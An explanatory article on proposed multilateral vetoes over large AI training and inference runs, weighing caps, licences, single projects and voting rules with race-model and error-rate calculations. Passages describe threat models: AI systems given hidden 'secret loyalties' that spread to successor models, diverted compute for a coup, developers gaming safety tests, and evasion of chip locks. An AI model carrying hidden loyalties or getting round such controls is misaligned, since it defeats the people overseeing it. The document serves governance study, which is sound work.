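# Multilateral vetoes over large uses of AI compute

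## What a multilateral veto over compute is

A multilateral veto over compute is a proposed rule that the largest uses of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) may go ahead only if enough of several independent parties, usually governments, agree. No such arrangement exists. Supporters offer it as a way out of a dilemma about who should build the most powerful AI systems. When many developers compete, each has a reason to skimp on safety, because rivals can pull ahead while it runs tests. A single developer would face less of that pressure, but the people running the project may then hold power that nobody else can check.

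Competition can keep even careful developers from testing as much as they would like because, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, they may have no way to find out whether their rivals are doing more testing too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do) with several. It lists less racing between Western developers and greater concentration of power as effects of a merger, and leaves open whether China would speed up in response. A veto is meant to provide some of the safety of a merger while several developers keep building, by giving other parties the right to stop the runs that worry them.

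### Compute, and why governments can get hold of it

Compute means processing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a computation is the number of FLOP it takes. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the model afterwards to answer questions or do work, often as many copies at once.

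An H100, a chip Nvidia makes for AI data centres, performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, which is closer to what developers get in practice, one chip would take more than 6,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. So developers wire tens of thousands of chips together and run them for months. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

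*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a report by nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry, explains why the amount of hardware behind large AI runs helps governments control them. Large runs are detectable, since thousands of chips in one place draw a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can supply one customer and refuse another. This is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can make more. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one runs. Control is easier still because only a handful of firms, and at some steps just one, can do the work of making an advanced chip.

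However, a government can't learn much about what chips are used for by counting them. As Shavit noted, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and at most the code and data differ. Control also gets harder after training. People can copy the weights undetected, and a copied model may run on consumer hardware because inference can work with much slower links between chips than training can. These problems make it appealing to require approval before a training run starts.

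### The shared start switch

Sastry and colleagues include a multilateral veto, which they call multiparty control, among twelve illustrative mechanisms for governing compute. They describe it in five paragraphs of a report more than seventy pages long.

A multilateral veto over compute would be a "start switch" for large computations, controlled by several parties or by one governing third party. The parties would use digital votes and vetoes to decide how developers can use large amounts of compute, so that the riskiest training runs and inference jobs get more scrutiny. The proposed mechanism is multisignature cryptography, which authorizes an action only when separate key holders have signed. Chip makers would change their hardware and software so that a workload runs only after all the parties have signed it, even if the developer owns the data centre, the chips and the code.

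For a domestic setting, the authors name government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible key holders. They add that whoever holds the rights needs an incentive to judge the risk accurately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explicitly describes the international version, in which a large run could need signatures from all, or a majority, of some set of governments.

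Sastry and colleagues say that key holders must learn the relevant features of the run, but some of those features are commercial secrets or affect individuals' privacy, so a regime would have to limit very carefully what it passes on. They mention zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and ask for more research. Shavit's list of properties that an inspector could check suggests what "relevant" might mean. It includes total compute, whether the training text contains code for exploiting security holes, how much of the training uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and how the model scores on tests of its capabilities. Test scores would be hard to use for a start switch, because key holders would have to decide before the model was trained.

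The authors cite a precedent in permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to open them. Dividing control makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge consequences for everyone else, but they acknowledge that it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a right to veto technical advances. They warn that other well-meant veto systems have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to advance. Here, for example, a party could refuse a large run meant to test a new safety method as easily as any other run.

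Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Not all nineteen endorse it, and the report states that they differ a good deal over which of its mechanisms, if any, are desirable. Two years later, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for feasibility in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and put multiparty control in the lowest of four classes. There was no prototype, and nobody had settled how to choose the signatories or what to do when one of them fails to respond.

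### Five choices that every such regime must make

**Which uses need permission.** The obvious trigger is a threshold in FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the size of a training run as an imprecise proxy for danger. Some very large runs may eventually be safe, while serious danger may come from inference or from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Any threshold aimed at the largest general systems would also miss a dangerous specialised model that took much less compute to train. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like OpenAI's GPT-4 took.

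Extending the veto to inference closes part of the gap. There is a case for doing this jointly, because *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that states that coordinate can see inference spread across borders, which no single regulator can. But the extension also exposes ordinary business to a veto. Petrie and colleagues would soften this by always allowing some computing, such as work on small clusters and specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe.

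In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the veto holders to be a few major states or blocs with real bargaining power, and suggest that smaller states could share one collective vote. They are discussing the power to approve changes to the rules built into chips, which differs slightly from the power to approve a single run, but the bargaining would probably be similar. A state that can wreck the agreement by staying out will ask for a veto as a condition of joining.

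**How many must agree.** The rule can require every holder's signature or a smaller number, such as four of five. If every holder must sign a training run, the most cautious or most hostile holder decides, since it can block the run alone. The effect is reversed for new restrictions. Aarne and Petrie observe that when every approver must sign a restriction, the most risk-tolerant one decides, since it can block the restriction alone. Some licence schemes would accept a signature from any one of several governments. This gives no government a veto, because a developer refused by four governments can go to a fifth.

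Under a multisignature lock, a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, so a government can stop a run by ignoring the request, without giving a reason. The regime could instead set a deadline after which silence counts as consent, but then a government would lose its veto if its ministry was too slow to reply.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a related problem with their own scheme, in which the chips' rules expire every few months unless the approvers sign new ones. If the approvers cannot agree, every chip locks down, so one holdout could extract concessions from all the others. An approver that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips would have even more reason to hold out, since its refusal would disable only its rivals' chips. Their remedy is to let a majority extend the old rules. That helps less with a veto over runs, because a new run has no earlier permission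 to extend. They also consider embracing the veto, on the argument that AI development affects all of humanity and so should have the consent of all major stakeholders.

**Whether permission can end during a run.** A start switch gives the holders a single decision, made when the least is known about the model. Petrie and colleagues propose licences that expire, so that the holders can withdraw permission by declining to renew. They argue that no other kind of remote off switch is reliable, because the owner of the chips controls what information reaches them and could block a signal to stop. Short licences give the holders more leverage but increase the number of times a developer could lose months of work.

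### How a veto differs from caps, licences, pauses and joint projects

A fixed cap sets the same limit for every developer in advance. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit all training above a set amount of compute and restrict research that would undermine the limit, but allow inference on existing systems to continue. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes tamper-proof FLOP caps. A cap has the advantage over a veto that nobody can use it to single out a rival's project. But it also blocks a large run even when the developer has made a convincing case that the run is safe.

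With a national licence, one government decides whether developers in its jurisdiction may proceed, and foreigners who might suffer from a bad decision have no say. Even this would go further than the laws Ansari surveys. The European Union's AI Act gives developers extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but does not require them to get approval first. A US executive order of October 2023 also did not require approval, only reports on large runs, and another order revoked it in January 2025.

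In a voluntary pause, the developer can stop and resume whenever it chooses, without outside permission. A rival has only the developer's word that it will stay stopped.

A multilateral veto is hardest to distinguish from a single international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one in which member countries fund a joint effort, ban frontier training outside it and vote on its major decisions. The leaders of every founding member also have access to kill switches in its data centres, which comes close to a veto. But the project has a single developer, and the members share in what it builds. Under a pure veto, the holders need not build anything, and separate developers can still race one another up to the threshold and between approvals.

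### One training run, from application to decision

Suppose that any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs permission, and a company wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. It has 200,000 chips as fast as the H100. At half their peak speed, the chips together perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so the run will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Permission requires signatures from four of the five governments that hold vetoes. A government that doesn't respond within thirty days is counted as refusing, and each licence lasts thirty days.

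The company's application states the planned compute, the location of the chips, the kinds of training data, the tests it will run during training and what it will do if a result is alarming. It does not disclose its code or exact training recipe. Two governments sign within a week. A third signs after the company agrees to extra tests of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The fourth has no safety objection but waits twenty-eight days to sign because it wants to protect an AI company of its own. The fifth refuses and gives no reason. Four signatures are enough, so the lock opens and the run begins. If the rule had required all five signatures, the fifth government's refusal would have blocked the run.

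The company needs three renewals to finish, so each government has four chances to refuse. The first renewal goes through. In the eighth week, the extra tests show that the half-trained model finds software vulnerabilities far better than the company predicted in its application, and the government that asked for those tests declines to renew. With only three signatures left, the licence lapses on day 60, and the chips can then run only small jobs that need no permission.

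By then the run has used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of the planned compute and five times the threshold. The company still has the half-trained weights. Whether it may run them depends on whether the regime also covers inference.

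## How concentrated AI development affects safety and power

The case for a veto starts from the premise that safety has economies of scale, meaning that it gets cheaper or better when developers share the work or when fewer of them build powerful AI. If that is false, there is much less reason to restrain competition, and a merger would concentrate power with little benefit to safety.

Economies of scale are easier to see in AI development itself. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that a model costs a huge amount to develop but very little to provide to each extra customer, and that rival companies' models are much alike. Such markets tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm serves everyone. This is a reason to expect fewer developers, but it doesn't show that those remaining will be careful.

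In a December 2024 piece for Forethought, updated in March 2025, Davidson and Hadshar compared how having one Western AGI project or several would affect racing, information security and power. Some of the evidence in readers' long replies slightly changed one author's view.

### Less racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of how competition leads developers to skimp on safety.

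In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

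A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with recklessness. When µ is 5, the average gap between two teams' capabilities is about 1.7, while dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

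At the Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams have chosen the same s. If one team cuts s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

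Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into them gives these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
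| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More enmity between teams never makes the AI race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Extra teams can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

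Development is always at least as safe when teams have no information as when they have full information. With full information, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, and among five teams the top two are quite likely to be close.

These results depend heavily on what the model leaves out. In the model, a team can always make its AI completely safe, and doing so only slows it down. A lone team therefore has no reason to skimp on safety and runs no risk. The model thus assumes that a single project is safe, so it can't be evidence for that. If nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI safe, a careful monopolist may fail too. The model also leaves out customers who reward safety, regulators, shared research and any harm from the team that comes second. And it counts a safe AI as a success even if the winner goes on to rule everyone else, except that rivals with high enmity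 dislike the result.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project would reduce racing in the West, though maybe not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

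The evidence for this race to the top is weak. One commenter noted in 2025 that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many users, the commenter included, had switched to them because they were more capable. One author agreed that this slightly weakened the case for consumer pressure, but doubted that a government project would do much better by default.

### Paying once for tests and security

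A good test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon takes about as much work to design whether developers use it on one model or ten. In 2025 companies were testing on different schedules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compares their policies by "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms). OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. She argues that a government project would need better-specified tests and risk thresholds than any existing framework had, and that developing them would take a major research effort. A single project would need to do this research only once.

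But companies can use the same tests without merging, because a government institute can write them and give them to everybody. Duplication also has some value, since a second developer with its own tests may notice a danger that the first developer's tests miss.

Security is a better argument for scale. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A single project would probably get that help, and would have more money than any of the companies it replaced. Davidson and Hadshar answer that the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies. In the comments, one of them guessed that the government could protect two to five projects at level 4, and maybe level 5, of a common five-level security scale.

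### Sharing safety findings

A company that discovers how to make its models more reliable has a commercial reason to keep the method from its competitors. One commenter complained that AI companies had shared little safety research with a direct use in products over the previous year, and said that giving away valuable secrets would nearly reverse their strategy. Researchers within a single project would have no commercial reason to hide results from one another.

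On the other hand, a single project might put all its effort into the wrong approach. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, where advocates of one large tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor, won most of the government funding for about half a century and work on other designs largely stopped. A third replied that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and materials anyway. The history is too disputed to be strong evidence, but Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research to reduce the risk of relying on one approach.

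One author added that a single responsible company could help everyone by finding and sharing a method of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) that keeps working as systems get more capable. His sceptical reader thought such a discovery, if it happened, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% for a company that merely developed and shared good safety practices.

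### Fewer sites to defend

If three companies are developing AI, a thief may need to break the security of only one. A commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three companies instead, the agency must split its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%. But its chance of stealing from at least one rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%.

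However, some security weaknesses increase with the number of people and buildings. One author imagined the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000, which would have more people who could leak or spy than the three companies combined. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. Another reader objected that model weights of a given capability are worth the same to a thief no matter who owns them. Davidson and Hadshar thought China would still try harder to steal from a single project, because the US decision to put everything into it would itself be a sign that AGI was worth stealing.

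They are unsure whether centralising would make theft less likely overall. They think it is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the means and the strongest motive.

### A lead to spend on a pause

The last benefit is more time for safety work. Merging the West's compute could speed up its AGI development and widen its lead over China, which would let the project pause for longer when AI passes human level, the point at which safety work may be most valuable.

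Merging US AI projects into one helps safety only if it increases the US lead over China. Davidson and Hadshar note that China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy, reduced innovation, or Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan could also slow the United States. Even a larger lead helps only if someone is willing to give up some of it for safety, which is harder for a president who set up the project to beat China.

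The authors conceded in the comments that a single project is easier to stop than several, because fewer people need convincing. A reader added that researchers who find a warning sign in a merged project can investigate before anyone moves on. Outside overseers would struggle to get the same result from separate companies, since most of the technical talent would probably stay there.

### What one project does to power

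A single AI project would have more resources than any one company does now, and no rivals to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems. Davidson and Hadshar worry that it could charge high prices for weaker models while keeping the strongest for itself, leaving everyone else behind. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited attention could work more closely with one project than with several.

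Their biggest fear is a coup followed by a permanent dictatorship. In the scenario Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, AI systems first replace AI researchers. At the time of the interview, hundreds of people helped develop a leading model, and many of them could have noticed tampering. If obedient AI systems do that work, one person at the top could order them to build in a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve that person's interests. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to every model they help build, including military ones.

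The leader could also divert some of the chips. Davidson expects a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies of its systems on the compute used to develop them. Diverting one percent of that compute would be like having a million very capable people plotting full time.

Having several AI companies doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power, because the first to automate its research could pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Fierce competition might also make secret loyalties in AI models easier to hide, because a chief executive can say there is no time for proper checks. But a second developer with comparable systems could test the first one's models for loyalties that its own staff missed or installed. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this argument supports having two or three projects but gives little support for having ten. He also thought that independent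 teams training separate systems within one project might provide some of the same check.

### Which danger is larger

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising AI development is probably net bad because it concentrates power. They are very uncertain about this, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if, for example, regulation fails to restrain Western companies or China has too few chips to respond. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, which is lower than many others do. They say they had not modelled the trade-off.

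One reader thought the whole argument depended on that low number, because if an AI takes over, it hardly matters how evenly humans had shared power beforehand. Another reader compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. With a 5% risk per project, five independent projects carry a total risk of about 23%. This reader thought an aligned system that arrived three months earlier might not help much, because it is easier to destroy humanity than to protect it.

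One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. He would rather have five projects of which two succeed than a single project with a two-in-five chance of success. This is reasonable while a failed system is weak enough for the successful ones to contain, but he conceded that a single project could easily become the better choice once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. He later wrote that other conversations had made him more worried about racing, and that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

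Whether concentrating AI development is a good idea depends heavily on how one views the risk of AI takeover. Even for those who fear takeover most, it is unclear whether merging Western AI development would reduce that risk, since it could make the race with China worse.

### What a veto could keep from each side

Davidson and Hadshar came close to suggesting a veto. One of their examples of well-governed competition is a rule that developers need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. One reader objected that rules this intrusive amounted to centralisation. An author replied that they had used "centralisation" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the large first stage of training, and that controlling who may start a training run is different from being the only one to have the technology.

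The author is right about possession, but a central body that approves every run still has a great deal of power. A multilateral veto divides that power too. The table compares the veto with the two alternatives, assuming that it covers every developer near the frontier and that nobody evades it.

| Gain or danger | Single project | Unregulated competition | Separate developers under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
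| Gain: less racing | Ends the race between Western companies, may intensify the one with China | Rewards whoever cuts precautions, with some pressure from customers and reputation | Sets a common pace for large runs, while smaller runs and new algorithms still race |
| Gain: shared costs of tests and security | One set of tests and one security budget | Every developer pays for its own | One common review, but separate security budgets |
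| Gain: shared findings and talent | Researchers can work together, perhaps all on the wrong approach | Companies keep what is commercially valuable | Reviewers see what applications disclose, and researchers stay apart |
| Gain: fewer sites to defend | Fewer systems, unless the project grows very large | Many sites, where the weakest may decide | As many sites as before, plus the reviewers' files |
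| Gain: time for a pause | Easy to stop, with a possibly larger lead to spend | A pause gives ground to the nearest rival | All covered developers can stop together, so none needs a lead over the others |
| Danger: secret loyalties | Few outsiders can detect them | Rivals can check one another's models | Rivals remain, and holders can demand inspections |
| Danger: monopoly over AI services | Severe, unless rules force the project to share | Limited while several companies stay close | Limited, unless holders approve only their favourites |
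| Danger: fusion with one government | Severe | Smaller, though the government will still want influence | Several governments control approval, and each may still dominate its own companies |
| Danger: one developer pulls far ahead | Present from the start | Possible once AI automates research | Holders can refuse the leader's next run, but may miss gains that need no large run |

In the race model, a veto would set a minimum for the safety level s. Without a veto, five teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that don't know their own or each other's capability choose s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the veto holders approve only projects with s of at least 0.9, every team chooses 0.9 and the chance falls to 10%. The same team still wins, because every team's score drops by the same amount.

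Regulators cannot observe s directly, so the veto holders would need tests that measure safety well, and developers would have every reason to pass those tests with as little effort as possible. The review could also do harm if it revealed to each team how close its rivals were. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the danger among five teams rises from 1% to 22% when this information goes from private to common knowledge. A strictly enforced safety floor would prevent this, but a weak review that leaked the information would give developers a new reason to hurry.

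By itself, the veto controls little beyond the pace and review of AI development. The best safety researchers would still work at separate companies, and their most important results might remain trade secrets. The veto holders could make sharing results a condition of approval, but a licence or treaty could include the same rule without a veto.

The same goes for security. In the commenter's example, three companies under a veto still face a 70% chance that a spy agency steals from at least one of them. To match the single project's 50%, the veto holders would have to reduce the agency's chance of stealing from each company to about 21%.

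A veto is most useful between countries. In the comments, one author argued that there was probably a stronger case for merging the US and Chinese projects than for merging the American ones, since the US government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. He also thought it very unlikely that the two countries would agree to a joint project. A shared veto requires less of them, because each side would keep its own developers, researchers and weights. But if China stays outside, a refusal by the other holders would only reduce the West's lead, as a pause in a single Western project would.

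### One training project with many sellers

A rival compromise in the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's post would have one Western project do all the pre-training, with strict rules banning it from nearly everything else. The project could still check its models for catastrophic risks and do the further training needed for those checks, including making AI agents for its own research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

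Unlike a veto, a joint project to pre-train the largest models would bring together the people who train them, and it could protect the weights with one set of defences, at least if companies adapted the models without receiving copies. Western developers would no longer race to pre-train larger models. Competition among the companies selling the adapted models should keep prices down, and the project would have no sales profits to spend on political lobbying.

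The companies could still race in post-training, which may be where much of the danger comes from. The project would also keep the AI research agents that make the one-person takeover Davidson describes possible. If its leader hid a loyalty in the base model, every company's products could inherit it, and there would be no independently trained model of similar strength to test them against.

The restrictions are also easier to reverse than competition is. Davidson and Hadshar themselves objected that checks on a single project are a matter of policy, which the project might ignore once it had enough power. The proposal has the same weakness, and its supporters say more work is needed to see whether the limits would hold. A government that abandoned these rules would own the only frontier model, whereas several companies would still own frontier models if it abandoned a veto agreement.

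Several governments could hold a veto over the restricted project's runs, much as the founding members would have kill switches in the international project that Forethought described in 2026. This would guard against a reckless run but do little about a hidden loyalty, because the governments would still have only the project's own models to inspect. A second restricted project would give them other models to compare, but it would also create a second site to defend.

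## How many parties should be able to refuse

Veto holders will sometimes sign off on a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. Requiring more signatures makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. It also gives each holder more power over everyone else, which a holder may use for purposes unrelated to safety.

### Letting a dangerous run through or blocking a safe one

Suppose that n holders review each run, and that k of them must sign before it can start. Each holder misjudges a run with probability e, and the errors are independent, so one holder's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A dangerous run goes ahead if at least k holders misjudge it. The chance of that is

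P(dangerous run passes) = Σ C(n, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. A safe run fails if more than n − k holders misjudge it, so the same sum, starting from i = n − k + 1, gives the chance of blocking a safe run.

If five holders each judge wrongly 20% of the time and four must sign, a dangerous run is approved when at least four misjudge it. The chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, and the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the total chance of approval is about 0.7%. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 applications, of which 100 are dangerous.

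| Signatures needed | Dangerous runs that pass | Safe runs that fail | Mistakes in 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.03 dangerous runs pass, 605 safe ones fail |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 0.7 dangerous runs pass, 236 safe ones fail |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8 dangerous runs pass, 52 safe ones fail |

Requiring a fourth signature stops about five more dangerous runs and blocks 184 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if letting a dangerous run through is at least 36 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring a fifth stops only 0.64 more dangerous runs on average and blocks another 369 safe ones, so unanimity makes sense only if letting a dangerous run through is at least 576 times as bad. People who think a bad run could kill everyone would easily accept that figure, but people who expect accidents that society can recover from would not. Nobody has measured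 how often governments misjudge AI runs, so the 20% error rate is only illustrative.

Requiring renewals means that more safe runs are blocked. The company in the earlier example needed one approval and three renewals, each with four of five signatures. If the holders judged a safe run afresh each time, it would pass all four decisions only 30% of the time. It would pass 79% of the time if three signatures were enough, and about 1% of the time if all five were required. Real holders would probably stick to their first judgement more often than this, so the actual share of safe runs blocked should be lower.

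It can also help to have more holders than required signatures. Three holders who must all sign approve 0.8% of dangerous runs and block 49% of safe ones. Adding two holders and requiring four signatures lowers both rates. But adding holders while still requiring all of them to sign blocks more runs, and with ten holders, 89% of safe runs would be blocked.

### The unilateralist's curse and its reverse

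Without a veto, a dangerous run can go ahead if just one developer believes it is safe. If five developers could each carry it out, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even when everyone wants what is best for the world. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when one landowner did so because he thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

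The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. Vetoes under a unanimity rule work the same way. The most pessimistic of five holders blocks a safe run 67% of the time, the same rate at which the most optimistic of five developers would start a dangerous one.

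Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy for both forms. In their five-agent model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is off by a random amount, and the vote does almost as well as a decision-maker who knows the true value. However, the model gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size. A regime meant to prevent irreversible disasters has a reason to require more than a majority to approve a use, because a developer can apply again after a mistaken refusal, while the harm from a mistaken approval could be permanent.

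According to the paper, limiting the vote to those able to act could bias it towards action, since others may have chosen not to develop the ability because they thought it a bad idea. For AI, this is an argument for giving some say to countries that have no frontier developers. The paper also makes a case for excluding a country that would go ahead whatever the result, because it would influence everyone else's decisions without giving up any freedom of its own.

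The main objection to their argument is that much historical progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and a forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up the concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. A veto over compute would also strongly discourage independent action, which is a reason to limit it to runs where a mistake could be catastrophic.

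### When the holders make the same mistake

If five governments all rely on the developer's own test results, their judgements aren't independent, and all five may miss a danger that the tests miss. The table shows two ways the holders can fail together. In the middle column, they all adopt a shared judgement half of the time, and that judgement is wrong 20% of the time. In the last column, there is a 5% chance that something, such as a rigged test or pressure from a powerful state, makes all five sign regardless of the danger.

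| Signatures needed | Independent errors | One shared judgement half of the time | 5% chance that all five sign regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% of dangerous runs pass, 67% of safe ones fail | 10.0% pass, 44% fail | 5.0% pass, 64% fail |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% pass, 26% fail | 10.3% pass, 23% fail | 5.6% pass, 25% fail |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% pass, 5.8% fail | 12.9% pass, 12.9% fail | 10.5% pass, 5.5% fail |

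If the veto holders err independently, requiring all five to approve lets through about a twentieth as many dangerous runs as requiring four of five. This advantage almost disappears when they share some of their errors, though unanimity still blocks far more safe runs. If they always reach the same judgement, every rule gives the same result as a single reviewer, approving 20% of dangerous runs and blocking 20% of safe ones.

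The last column adapts a formula from Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*. The paper is about the Sanhedrin, a court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law and freed the defendant if all its judges voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense if someone may have captured the court, because a captured court votes unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a lone dissent is evidence that the judges were free to disagree. For five holders who are each right 80% of the time, five signatures are weaker evidence of safety than four once the chance of capture exceeds about 0.5%.

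A veto regime could hardly reject a run because every holder approved it, and holders could get around such a rule by arranging for one of them to refuse. But the regime could borrow another Sanhedrin practice, having junior judges vote first so that they wouldn't defer to their seniors. Smaller countries could submit their decisions before larger ones. It would help even more if each holder had its own experts and ran its own tests.

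### When a holder votes against its own evidence

A holder might also sign for a run that its own tests suggest is dangerous. Under unanimity, its refusal matters only if the other four holders sign. If each of them signs only when its own tests look good, their signatures imply four good results against one bad one, a combination 64 times as likely for a safe run as for a dangerous one. If one run in ten is dangerous, the odds that this one is safe are 576 to 1, so the holder may decide that its own result was a mistake.

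Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this problem for juries. If every juror reasons this way, a vote to convict is weaker evidence of what that juror believes. The paper showed that requiring unanimity can make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and that larger juries may convict the innocent more often.

The same reasoning applies to the five veto holders. Suppose they all think that letting a dangerous run through is 40 times as bad as blocking a safe one. In the equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, a holder with a bad test result signs anyway about 27% of the time. Unanimity then lets through 1.2% of dangerous runs and blocks 55% of safe ones. A four-of-five rule lets through only 0.7% of dangerous runs and blocks only 26% of safe ones, because no holder gains by going against its own tests. A holder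 with a bad result can change the outcome only when exactly three of the other four sign. There are then three good results and two bad ones, so the odds that the run is safe are 36 to 1, below the 40 to 1 the holder requires.

Discussion before the vote can remove much of the problem. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials or limited communication to the jury model and finds conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. When they do, unanimity outperforms every other rule. Governments could also talk before voting, and a refusal that lets the developer apply again is a bit like a mistrial. But jurors in these models want the right verdict, while governments may also want an advantage over one another, which would give them a reason to exaggerate their test results.

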